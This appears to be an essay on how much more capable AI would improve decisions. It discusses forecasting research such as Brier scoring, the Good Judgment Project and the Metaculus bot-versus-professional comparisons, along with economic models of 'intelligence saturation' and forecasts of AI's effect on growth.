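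OpenAI now makes the same division Smith does. Its help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the Instant model as suited to "everyday questions" and the Thinking model as suited to more complex tasks. In August 2026 the company made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and added a button that makes it think for longer, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6免费了？* (2026). Users have to notice that a question is harder than it looks before they have a reason to press the button, and people who say that the ball costs 10 cents would not notice. Automatic switching could have helped them if the software had detected that the question was tricky.

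Some improvements are obvious immediately. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave the example of someone in San Francisco asking whether they will get wet cycling to the beach after work. GPT-5.5 Instant went through the rain, wind, temperature and fog. An updated GPT-5.6 Sol first said that rain was very unlikely, then warned of a headwind and recommended a light windproof jacket. Any cyclist can see that the second answer is more useful. OpenAI also reported that the share of answers with factual errors had fallen by 68%. That improvement probably matters more, but users would notice it only if they checked the facts.

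People who pay for each use spend more on stronger models, at least for some work. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. Overall, price had little effect on demand. Customers kept using expensive models for complex or critical work and sent light tasks to cheaper, faster ones. Very low prices seem to have led people to use models for many more tasks.

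We would expect that pattern if capability helped little on easy questions, but the traffic doesn't show whether a task is light because it is easy or because little depends on it. Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers and businesses, who can often test whether a model's code works before they pay for more of it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can't test the advice that way, and may pay for a stronger model because of its reputation or stay with a weaker one because of its kind tone.

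## How much room is left to improve predictions about people and events?

Someone who asks whether to leave a job needs advice and also predictions, such as how likely the company is to fail. These predictions fall between Smith's two examples because a forecaster, like a diner, has to weigh partial information, but researchers can score the forecast once the outcome is known.

### Scoring a forecast

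Nobody can judge a forecaster from a single result, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts, often with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

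Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is low if events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of events that happen.

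Suppose that 30 of a city's 100 new restaurants close within a year. The base rate is 30%, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone who tries to predict which ones will close. Here is how four forecasters would score:

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every restaurant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 50% for one half, where 25 close, and 10% for the other, where 5 close | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
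| The same two halves, but 60% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100% for the 30 that close and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The third forecaster knows as much as the second but exaggerates. The exaggeration is fairly easy to correct because a record of past forecasts shows how large it is. Resolution is harder to improve because it requires some knowledge of which restaurants are in trouble.

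Despite its name, the uncertainty term measures error that a forecaster can remove, and the fourth forecaster removes all of it. The scores don't show how much error is irreducible in practice, so a forecaster whose score stays at 0.17 may have done everything possible or may have missed something obvious.

### A predicted ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They think AI dominates chess because the game rewards fast calculation, which matters little in most real tasks. They expect most of the remaining forecasting error to be unavoidable, so they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and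 have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

This claim is close to Smith's suspicion about lunch, but it concerns something researchers can score. It is still open to some dispute because Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully", and they say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration. An AI that beat people only by exaggerating less might not count against their claim.

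The point about speed seems weaker for forecasting than for most tasks. A forecaster with a hundred open questions could revise every forecast each time the news changes, but few people have the time or patience. The best study of human forecasters suggests that frequent revision matters a good deal.

### What made some people better forecasters?

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of its volunteers made over two years. The 199 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. On an average day, volunteers' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about 75% of the time, compared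 with 47% for guessing. (Some questions had more than two possible answers.)

Some volunteers consistently predicted better than others. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. If success had been mostly luck, the early leaders would have fallen back to the average.

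This table shows how strongly various things went with accuracy:

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The intelligence score combined several tests. One of them, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, was the closest to a test of fluid intelligence, and scores on it alone had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy.

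Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, so these two correlations reflect cause and effect. If half the volunteers worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that team members were about 0.63 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked alone. Based on the observed correlation between intelligence and accuracy, a lone forecaster would have needed to be nearly three standard deviations more intelligent to match that accuracy, or a little over two after correcting for noise in the pattern puzzles.

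That comparison understates the effect of intelligence, because the volunteers were all graduates and did about as well as MIT students on questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Intelligence would probably matter more in a group with a wider range of ability. Team members also shared news articles and argued about the evidence, so part of what they gained was information.

The correlation between revising forecasts and accuracy is high partly because someone who updates a forecast the day before a vote knows more than someone who last looked in March. The keenest volunteers may also have been better in other ways. But more intelligent volunteers revised more often, which accounts for part of their greater accuracy.

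Practice seems to have narrowed the advantage of ability. The correlation between scores on the pattern puzzles and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. The later questions may have depended less on ability, but the drop fits the results for familiar logic puzzles and for experienced racegoers. Practice may narrow the gap less in choosing lunch, because diners don't get feedback like the Brier scores the volunteers saw throughout.

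Mellers and colleagues' results explain differences between people, but they don't measure how close the best forecasters came to the limit of what can be predicted. They do show that ordinary volunteers had plenty of room to improve. The trained teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction have already made many of these improvements, so AI may have less room to do better than them.

### AI draws level with professionals

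In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus that is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

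Rank in the Cup depends on how many questions an entrant answers as well as on judgement, so software that answers every question starts with an advantage over most people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring contest. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered at least that many.

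Metaculus also runs a better-controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(p/q)

where p is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the professionals gave. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season so far:

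| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score about −20 if they had given a 49% chance to something that happened, when the professionals had given it 60%. They would score −0.26 if they had given it 59.8%.

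The latest result is a statistical tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could still be modestly better, but a gap as large as the one in spring 2025 is very unlikely. The professionals also did better as individuals than as a team. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

It is less clear that more intelligent models caused the improvement. In the spring season, Metaculus ran 65 bots with nearly identical instructions, so they differed mainly in their model. With reasoning effort set high, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 against the other bots in this group, while o3, which is about eight months older, scored 8.5. GPT-5.2 scored 6.5 at the standard setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 with more reasoning and 6.2 without. The margins of error were around three or four points, so more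 reasoning may have helped a little or not at all.

For the first time in the series, none of these simple bots reached the top ten that season. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches for each question, read the pages that would decide the answer, and combined the results of repeated attempts. Metaculus cautions that it can't say which of these features helped. Still, the results suggest that finding and combining information helped a lot, as it did for the human teams.

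Other comparisons show similar results but have weaker human benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a term first used for the top 2% of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human benchmark that isn't being updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

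A second objection concerns the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasters on these questions receive the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, after adjusting for the number of entrants, none of the 527 clearly did better than copying that price. The market may be near the limit of how accurate predictions can be, or nobody may have built a system yet that adds much to the price.

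### A ceiling or a crossing point?

If irreducible error limits both people and AI, they should end up equally accurate and stay that way. If AI is still improving, it should overtake people at some point, and around that time the results would look the same as if both had reached the limit. The jump between 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which is happening, since a rapid rise can end at a ceiling.

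In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast much better than top humans. He estimates that Metaculus's professionals beat someone who says 50% to everything by about 0.13 Brier points, which gives them a score of about 0.12, where 0 is perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor must think that nearly all of this remaining error is impossible to remove, while Alexander thinks better forecasting could remove a fair part of it.

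The main evidence Alexander argues against is a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football and 6% for film revenues. He replies that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, with salary caps and drafts that keep teams evenly matched. The simple model of film revenues already included how many screens would show each film and how often people had searched for it, so it could distinguish a blockbuster from a small independent production.

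These are good reasons not to apply the 3% and 6% to geopolitics, but they don't show how much forecasts could improve. To estimate that, Alexander supposes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. In one version, he assumes the gap between perfect and human performance is as large in forecasting as it appears to be in chess. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the comparison. He describes much of the calculation as guesswork. Using the chess gap in particular assumes that forecasting has similar room for improvement, which is the point in question, because chess players, unlike forecasters, can see the whole position.

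Even the largest of these improvements would look small to someone who asked a single question. But someone who made thousands of bets could profit from a difference of four percentage points, just as an agent can earn money from a small advantage in haggling.

Further seasons of the Metaculus comparison could show which of the two views is right, if they include enough questions. The spring results imply that the difference between the teams has a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. A season of about 100 questions would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points, while detecting a two-point lead with the same probability would take about 650 questions, or six to seven seasons. So if bots pull far ahead, we should know within a year or so, but it would be hard to tell whether the ceiling is slightly above human performance or exactly at it.

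Averaging the two teams' forecasts could give an answer sooner. If both teams had extracted everything from the same information, they would give the same probabilities, and averaging would change nothing. If the average beat both teams, each must have noticed something the other missed, so neither would be at the limit. In Metaculus's spring results, the best single bot trailed the professionals by about 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by only about 2. This may be a sign of the same effect among bots, though the differences are within the noise.

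A continued tie would be harder to interpret if the professionals started relying on AI, because the two teams' results would become more similar whether or not a ceiling existed. The most informative result would be if several generations of models improved greatly at other work but not at forecasting, even with better searches and more time to think.

AI might also match people on standard questions but not on the ones that matter for decisions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still need to test. These are predictions of what will happen if something else happens first. A person deciding whether to leave a job needs two of them, one for staying and one for leaving, and will only learn how one turns out.

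### Predicting individual lives

Individual lives have been much harder to predict than world events. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of some 4,200 families, covering the child's birth to age nine.

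The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation between families in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 30%, explaining 20% of the variation would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.17, roughly what the second restaurant forecaster achieved. Explaining 5% would lower it only to about 0.20.

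More sophisticated methods hardly helped. The best entries were only slightly better than the organisers' simple benchmark, which used just four facts about each family, such as the mother's education and an earlier measure of the same outcome. Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting, and only weakly on the method. We would expect this if the data lacked facts needed to predict some children's outcomes, because even a much better statistician would then be wrong about the same children.

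But the challenge tested only one set of data, and 4,200 families is a small sample for learning how thousands of facts combine. Much can also happen to a child between nine and 15. World events are hard to predict that far ahead too. Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and they cite earlier research in which political experts forecasting up to five years ahead often struggled to beat simple statistical rules. Predictions may therefore have been better for elections than for lives partly because they looked months ahead rather than years.

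In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to find out why their outcomes were hard to predict. They conclude that we should expect such unpredictability in many cases, even with complex algorithms and large amounts of data. Better information could help with influences on these lives that the questionnaire left out, but not with those that came after the last survey.

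Poor resolution still leaves room for useful advice, because people may be wrong about the base rate. Suppose someone about to open a restaurant believes that only 5% of new ones close within a year, when the true figure is 30%. If they forecast 5% for every new restaurant in the city, their calibration error would be 0.0625 and their Brier score about 0.27. Learning the base rate would lower the score to 0.21, a bigger improvement than the second forecaster gained by studying every restaurant. Dawson measured a similar kind of error when he compared people's survival estimates with life tables. An adviser can correct such errors without great intelligence if they have the table and the client believes it.

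## What do these returns imply for forecasts of AI's economic impact?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ enormously. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts the hopes of AI researchers with a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040, or less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Much of the disagreement is about the returns to extra capability across a whole economy.

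### Are able people already close to the best possible?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that people are already close to the limit of intelligence. In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations, and says this ratio has a best possible value. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which eventually makes hardly any difference. He grants that clever individuals are not quite at the limit and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower version of this argument about election forecasters.

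Chollet had made a related argument in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered it that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. One of his examples shows what is right in Chollet's picture and what could be wrong with it. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A simple rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). After a couple of hundred flips, the rule's estimate is close to 73%, and there is little room left to improve on it, since even someone who knew the bias from the start would predict hardly any better.

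Suppose the flips come out heads, tails, tails, over and over. The rule's forecast settles at a one-in-three chance of heads, which gives a Brier score of about 0.22. A person soon spots the pattern and scores close to 0. Anyone who had only the rule could easily mistake that 0.22 for irreducible error.

So Chollet's claim needs a reason to think people aren't in the position of the rule. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that for many problems they are. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner still has to relate them a few at a time, and will miss a pattern that depends on all of them together. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among a great many parts. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades.

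Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, so its success came from memory and speed, not from efficient use of experience. That would save his definition of intelligence but make it less useful for forecasting, because AlphaFold's protein structures have the same economic value whether or not it counts as intelligent.

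Towell's argument is weaker when he appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats the others across all possible problems. Chollet used the same theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns, whereas our world has patterns. His reply also applies to Towell's use of the theorem, though the AlphaFold example doesn't depend on it.

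Yudkowsky also points to the gap between chimpanzees and people, where a difference in intelligence brought an enormous difference in control over the environment. This shows that returns were steep up to human intelligence, but it is little evidence of what the returns are above it. In mathematics, Olympiad scores predict later achievement even among the most able teenagers, and AI has since surpassed the best mathematicians, so people can't have been near the limit in that field. Evolution also gives little reason to expect people to be near the limit. The brain uses up to a fifth of a person's energy, and evolution may have stopped enlarging it because food was scarce rather than because more intelligence had stopped helping. Chollet could still be right about everyday decisions, such as choosing lunch.

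### What else a clever machine needs

Amodei's essay is more useful to a forecaster than Chollet's ball analogy because it examines what limits the marginal return to intelligence in each field. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world (cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is), missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit AI most at first, then less as it finds ways around them, for example by designing experiments that reveal more. His estimate of a tenfold speedup in biology is a guess about how much these limits will weaken.

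Other writers accept much of the list but emphasize one item. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, remarks on how "weirdly unchanged" the world looks, and blames governance and other frictions. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the resulting drugs would still need approval from the US drug regulator.

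Clifford Sosin argues that the need for contact with reality limits what intelligence can do. Reasoning fills the gaps between facts we already have. In mathematics, code and most administrative work, those gaps are smooth enough for reasoning to fill on its own. In biology or economics, reasoning can't replace testing, according to dsebastien's summary of the argument in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*. Smith adds that even unlimited data might not help in a chaotic system, because a tiny error in measuring the present becomes a huge error in predicting the future.

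Sosin's division is close to the one between formal and informal tasks, but his depends on how easily someone can check an answer, which also determines how easily developers can train a model. The two divisions differ for a new drug, because whether it works is a question with a checkable answer, but checking takes years and requires patients. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the same obstacle for self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. These have to fail in real conditions before anyone can correct them, and people may not want to use them while they still fail.

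A forecast depends on which of these writers is right. If Teslo is right, changing the law could produce large gains within a few years, even with today's models. If Sosin is right, the gains will grow with the number of laboratories, robots and trial volunteers. If Chollet is right that people already do a particular task about as well as any mind could, neither changing the law nor adding laboratories, robots and volunteers would make AI much better at it than people are.

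### A model with a ceiling

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu turn the idea of a missing ingredient into a model. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which can be done remotely, and physical work, which must be done in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with infinite intelligence, who would still miss some balls because arms can only move so fast. Kording and Marinescu also give an example similar to Smith's lunch when they write that, as far as they know, no recipe would dramatically increase people's enjoyment of food.

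Leaving out the details of how labour and capital produce each part, total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

Y = (w·P^ρ + (1 − w)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight on physical output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of output can stand in for the other. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes

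Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If P and I both start at 1, so does Y. Raising I to 10 while P stays at 1 lifts Y to 1.82. Raising I to 100 lifts it to 1.98, and no amount of intelligence takes it past 2. Economists call P and I complements when σ is below 1, and a ceiling of this kind exists whenever they are. But its height depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 100 | Ceiling |
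|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1.33 | 3.72 | 18.8 | None |

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 as their baseline and try values from 0.5 to 0.9, as well as 1.33 to show what happens without a ceiling. They acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity directly, and they took 0.6 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. The top row matches an illustrative calculation by Jones, in which GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

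The ceiling also depends on the weight given to physical output. Kording and Marinescu's baseline sets this weight at only 0.2, a number they picked for illustration, which raises the ceiling at σ = 0.6 from 2.83 to about 11. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 120 years to expand elevenfold, so a forecaster can believe in saturation and still expect AI to transform the economy.

The ceiling on output also rises with physical capacity, P. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and I = 10, another tenfold increase in intelligence adds 0.16 to output, while doubling physical capacity adds about 1.5. Once AI is plentiful, growth therefore depends mostly on how fast physical capacity expands. Kording and Marinescu expect it to expand slowly. American capital of all kinds grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years. The average price of an industrial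 robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline is slowing.

A reader of Kording's post objected that robots may be short of intelligence rather than hardware, in which case better AI would improve them almost as quickly as it improves itself. We can't judge this from the price of a robot arm, because software that lets a welding arm also sort laundry raises P without changing what the arm costs. But a factory still has to build each arm, and people or machines have to repair it. If the reader is right, better AI raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, unless robots can also build and maintain more robots.

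In the same model's baseline, wages first rise as AI takes over intelligence work, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months during the changeover, wages instead rise and then level off. The model seems to account for falling prices, despite another reader's complaint that it leaves them out, because Kording and Marinescu measure a wage by how much output the worker adds.

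Their evidence that saturation has begun is weaker than the algebra. They cite the pay plateau among top Swedish earners, which doesn't appear in Finland or Norway. They also cite surveys in which AI saved Danish chatbot users about 3% of their time and American users 5.4% in late 2024, or 1.4% averaged over everyone, including nonusers. The savings would also be small if people were still learning to use the tools. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* has better evidence for complements. We each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but our productivity hasn't risen by anything close to that factor.

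### Small gains, repeated often

Small improvements to everyday decisions would probably add little relative to the size of the economy, even though people make so many of them. Suppose 250 million American adults each make ten small purchases a day, and an AI assistant makes each purchase worth five cents more to the buyer. The gain would be about $46 billion a year, or 0.15% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Improving higher-stakes decisions could add more. If better judgement about whom to hire and what to build added 1% to the value of half the economy's work, the gain would be $150 billion a year.

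As AI gets cheaper, it becomes worth using for more decisions. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an analysis that costs $10 today will cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two. In the earlier restaurant example, halving a diner's error was worth $1.50 a lunch, so the analysis wouldn't be worth buying today but would be next year, even though it would improve the lunch by the same amount.

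Smith doesn't think a ceiling on individual intelligence would prevent large gains, and he gives three reasons. One is that anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more copies of an AI, while the number of clever people depends on the birth rate. Copies of a purely mental worker are still subject to Kording and Marinescu's ceiling, however, because they increase I but not P. Smith agreed in the comments on Noahpinion that copying raises capital per worker in the long run but doesn't make output grow forever.

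His second reason is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip factories so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says even Zeiss doesn't know exactly how it does this, because the method consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows different ones. He imagines companies recording their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, so that AI can collect the tricks and suggest new ones to try. This would raise physical output directly, and in the model such a gain is worth far more than another tenfold increase in intelligence. But a reader called the idea speculative, and each new trick would still have to be tested on real glass.

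Third, Smith thinks there may be regularities too complicated for people to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". Linguists never reduced conversation to simple rules, yet language models converse well. If economies or turbulent air work the same way, error that now looks irreducible may be reducible, like the score of 0.22 on the repeating coin. The same reader pointed out that engineers already use simple feedback to control many systems whose laws they can't write down, and that AI has added little so far. The Fragile Families Challenge is also discouraging, because complex methods hardly beat a simple benchmark, although its sample was too small to rule out such patterns.

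AI could improve everyday decisions without superhuman intelligence, and this gain is more certain. Smith's ceiling applies to the best possible adviser, but most people don't decide as well as the most thoughtful person they know. An AI that only matched that person could help a great deal wherever ordinary mistakes have serious consequences. For example, some of the hospital outpatients Gottfredson describes couldn't tell how many pills to take, and current models can easily read the label correctly.

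It is uncertain whether the people who need this help will get it. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, find that AI helped weaker workers most in the majority of early studies, including studies of customer support, programming and professional writing. In chess, stronger players gained more. They call the evidence inconclusive and expect the effect to depend on how much time people have. Time pressure favours more able people because users have to ask the right question and check the answer quickly, without the chance to try again that a whole evening would give them. They also cite an experiment in which students with ChatGPT did better on practice exercises but worse in an exam without it. This is a serious drawback in a school, but it matters less for a patient who can keep the assistant.

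### When one person's gain is another's loss

Some of what people gain by using better AI is money that other people lose. In Anthropic's office market, most of the stronger agent's better prices came at the expense of the people on the other side of the deal. Similarly, a competent adviser would have saved each borrower who made the home-loan mistake nearly $4,000, and the lender would have lost roughly the same amount. We may well prefer that the borrower keep the money, but moving it from lender to borrower doesn't make the economy larger.

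In a contest, stronger AI can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose two companies are in court over $10 million, and each has an even chance of winning. If one spends $1 million on better AI and its chance rises to 70%, its expected winnings rise by $2 million. If the other then does the same, the odds return to even, and the companies have spent $2 million between them. Each purchase made sense for the company that made it, but an analyst who judged the value of AI by what the companies paid for it would count the whole $2 million as a benefit.

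Contests of this kind, along with the superstar effect, make the market value of capability a poor guide to its value for society. AI companies could earn very large revenues from small advantages in trading, advertising and litigation while national output barely grew. Some contests have useful by-products. For example, a trader with better forecasts makes share prices more accurate, which helps investors put money into the right companies. But the trader's profit is usually much bigger than that benefit.

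### Which kinds of judgement become more valuable?

If AI improves formal work a lot and ordinary judgement very little, judgement becomes the scarce input and people who have it should earn more. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) gives a more detailed answer by separating two kinds of judgement from the skill of carrying out a task.

They call the ability to notice that something could be better "opportunity judgement". In the simplest version of their model, a designer finds an improvement with probability γ, carries it out for a net benefit M, and looks for another, until one day there is nothing left to find. The expected total is

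V = γM/(1 − γ)

A designer with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, while a designer with γ = 0.9 makes nine. If design software raises the net benefit of each improvement from $100 to $200, the first designer gains $100 and the second gains $900. Better tools therefore always make opportunity judgement more valuable in this model.

"Payoff judgement" is knowing what to do once you know the facts. An AI that diagnoses diseases is worth little to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat them. Better tools usually make this kind of judgement more valuable too, but not always. People make less effort when they have a tool, and if they cut back so much that they succeed less often than before, good payoff judgement is worth less because they have fewer successes to apply it to. Skill at carrying out the task loses value because the tool supplies it.

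Agrawal and colleagues conclude that inequality may fall at first, as AI makes up for weak skills, and later rise as it multiplies differences in judgement. They find some support in a university debating competition where a researcher gave an AI tool to randomly chosen contestants. The tool made the weaker debaters clearer, while the stronger ones improved at rhetoric and at refuting their opponents.

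In daily life, opportunity judgement includes noticing that a credit card offer requires a calculation, or that a question is worth putting to the slower model. The result assumes that the tool leaves γ unchanged, which may not remain true. An assistant that read its owner's bank statements and brought up the credit card unasked would do the noticing for them, and people with poor opportunity judgement would then gain the most.

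### A forecast by type of task

We can make a rough forecast by multiplying each kind of work's share of the economy by its gain from more capable AI. The ten-year gains in the table below are assumptions, as is the split between the first two rows. The 30% share for physical work is Kording and Marinescu's baseline, but it is as high as 44% under other definitions they consider.

| Kind of work | Share of economy | Gain if AI barely improves judgement | Adds to output | Gain if AI improves judgement moderately | Adds to output |
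|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, with checkable answers | 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Informal judgement, advice and communication | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Physical and in-person | 30% | 0% | 0.0% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.0% | | 18.5% |

The totals amount to about 0.9% and 1.7% of extra growth a year. Both columns assume the same success in formal work, so the whole difference comes from work that relies on judgement. Each percentage point of improvement in judgement adds as much as two and a half points in formal work, because there is more judgement work. A forecaster who knows exactly how good AI will become at mathematics and code, but not whether it will improve ordinary judgement, can't say which column is closer to the truth. Formal work matters too, since a gain of 20% there instead of 40% would reduce the first total to 5%, not far from Jones and Tonetti's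 4%.

Adding up the rows is accurate only for small gains, because it ignores that the three kinds of work are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, the totals fall slightly, to 7.2% and 17.6%. The correction grows with the formal gain. If AI made formal work free and unlimited and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 27% in the first case and 41% in the second. It would rise by more if people moved into the other kinds of work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example of why the gain is limited. If research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, and AI does all the summarising, progress depends on the pipetting.

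When intelligence and other inputs are complements, the part of the economy that AI improves also earns a shrinking share of income. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, intelligence work earns half of all income at the start but only 9% once I reaches 10, because its price falls so far. Cowen similarly argues that real industries that improve slowly take up a growing part of the economy, so further improvement in the fast ones counts for less.

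Data on how people use AI fit the low figure for physical work, at least so far. Kording and Marinescu cite records from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot that show less use in jobs such as transport and food preparation. Usage is a poor measure of value, though, because a thousand questions about dinner may be worth less than one about a suspicious lump. Time saved is a better measure. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, Americans reported time savings of 1.4%, or 0.7% a year. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to productive use.

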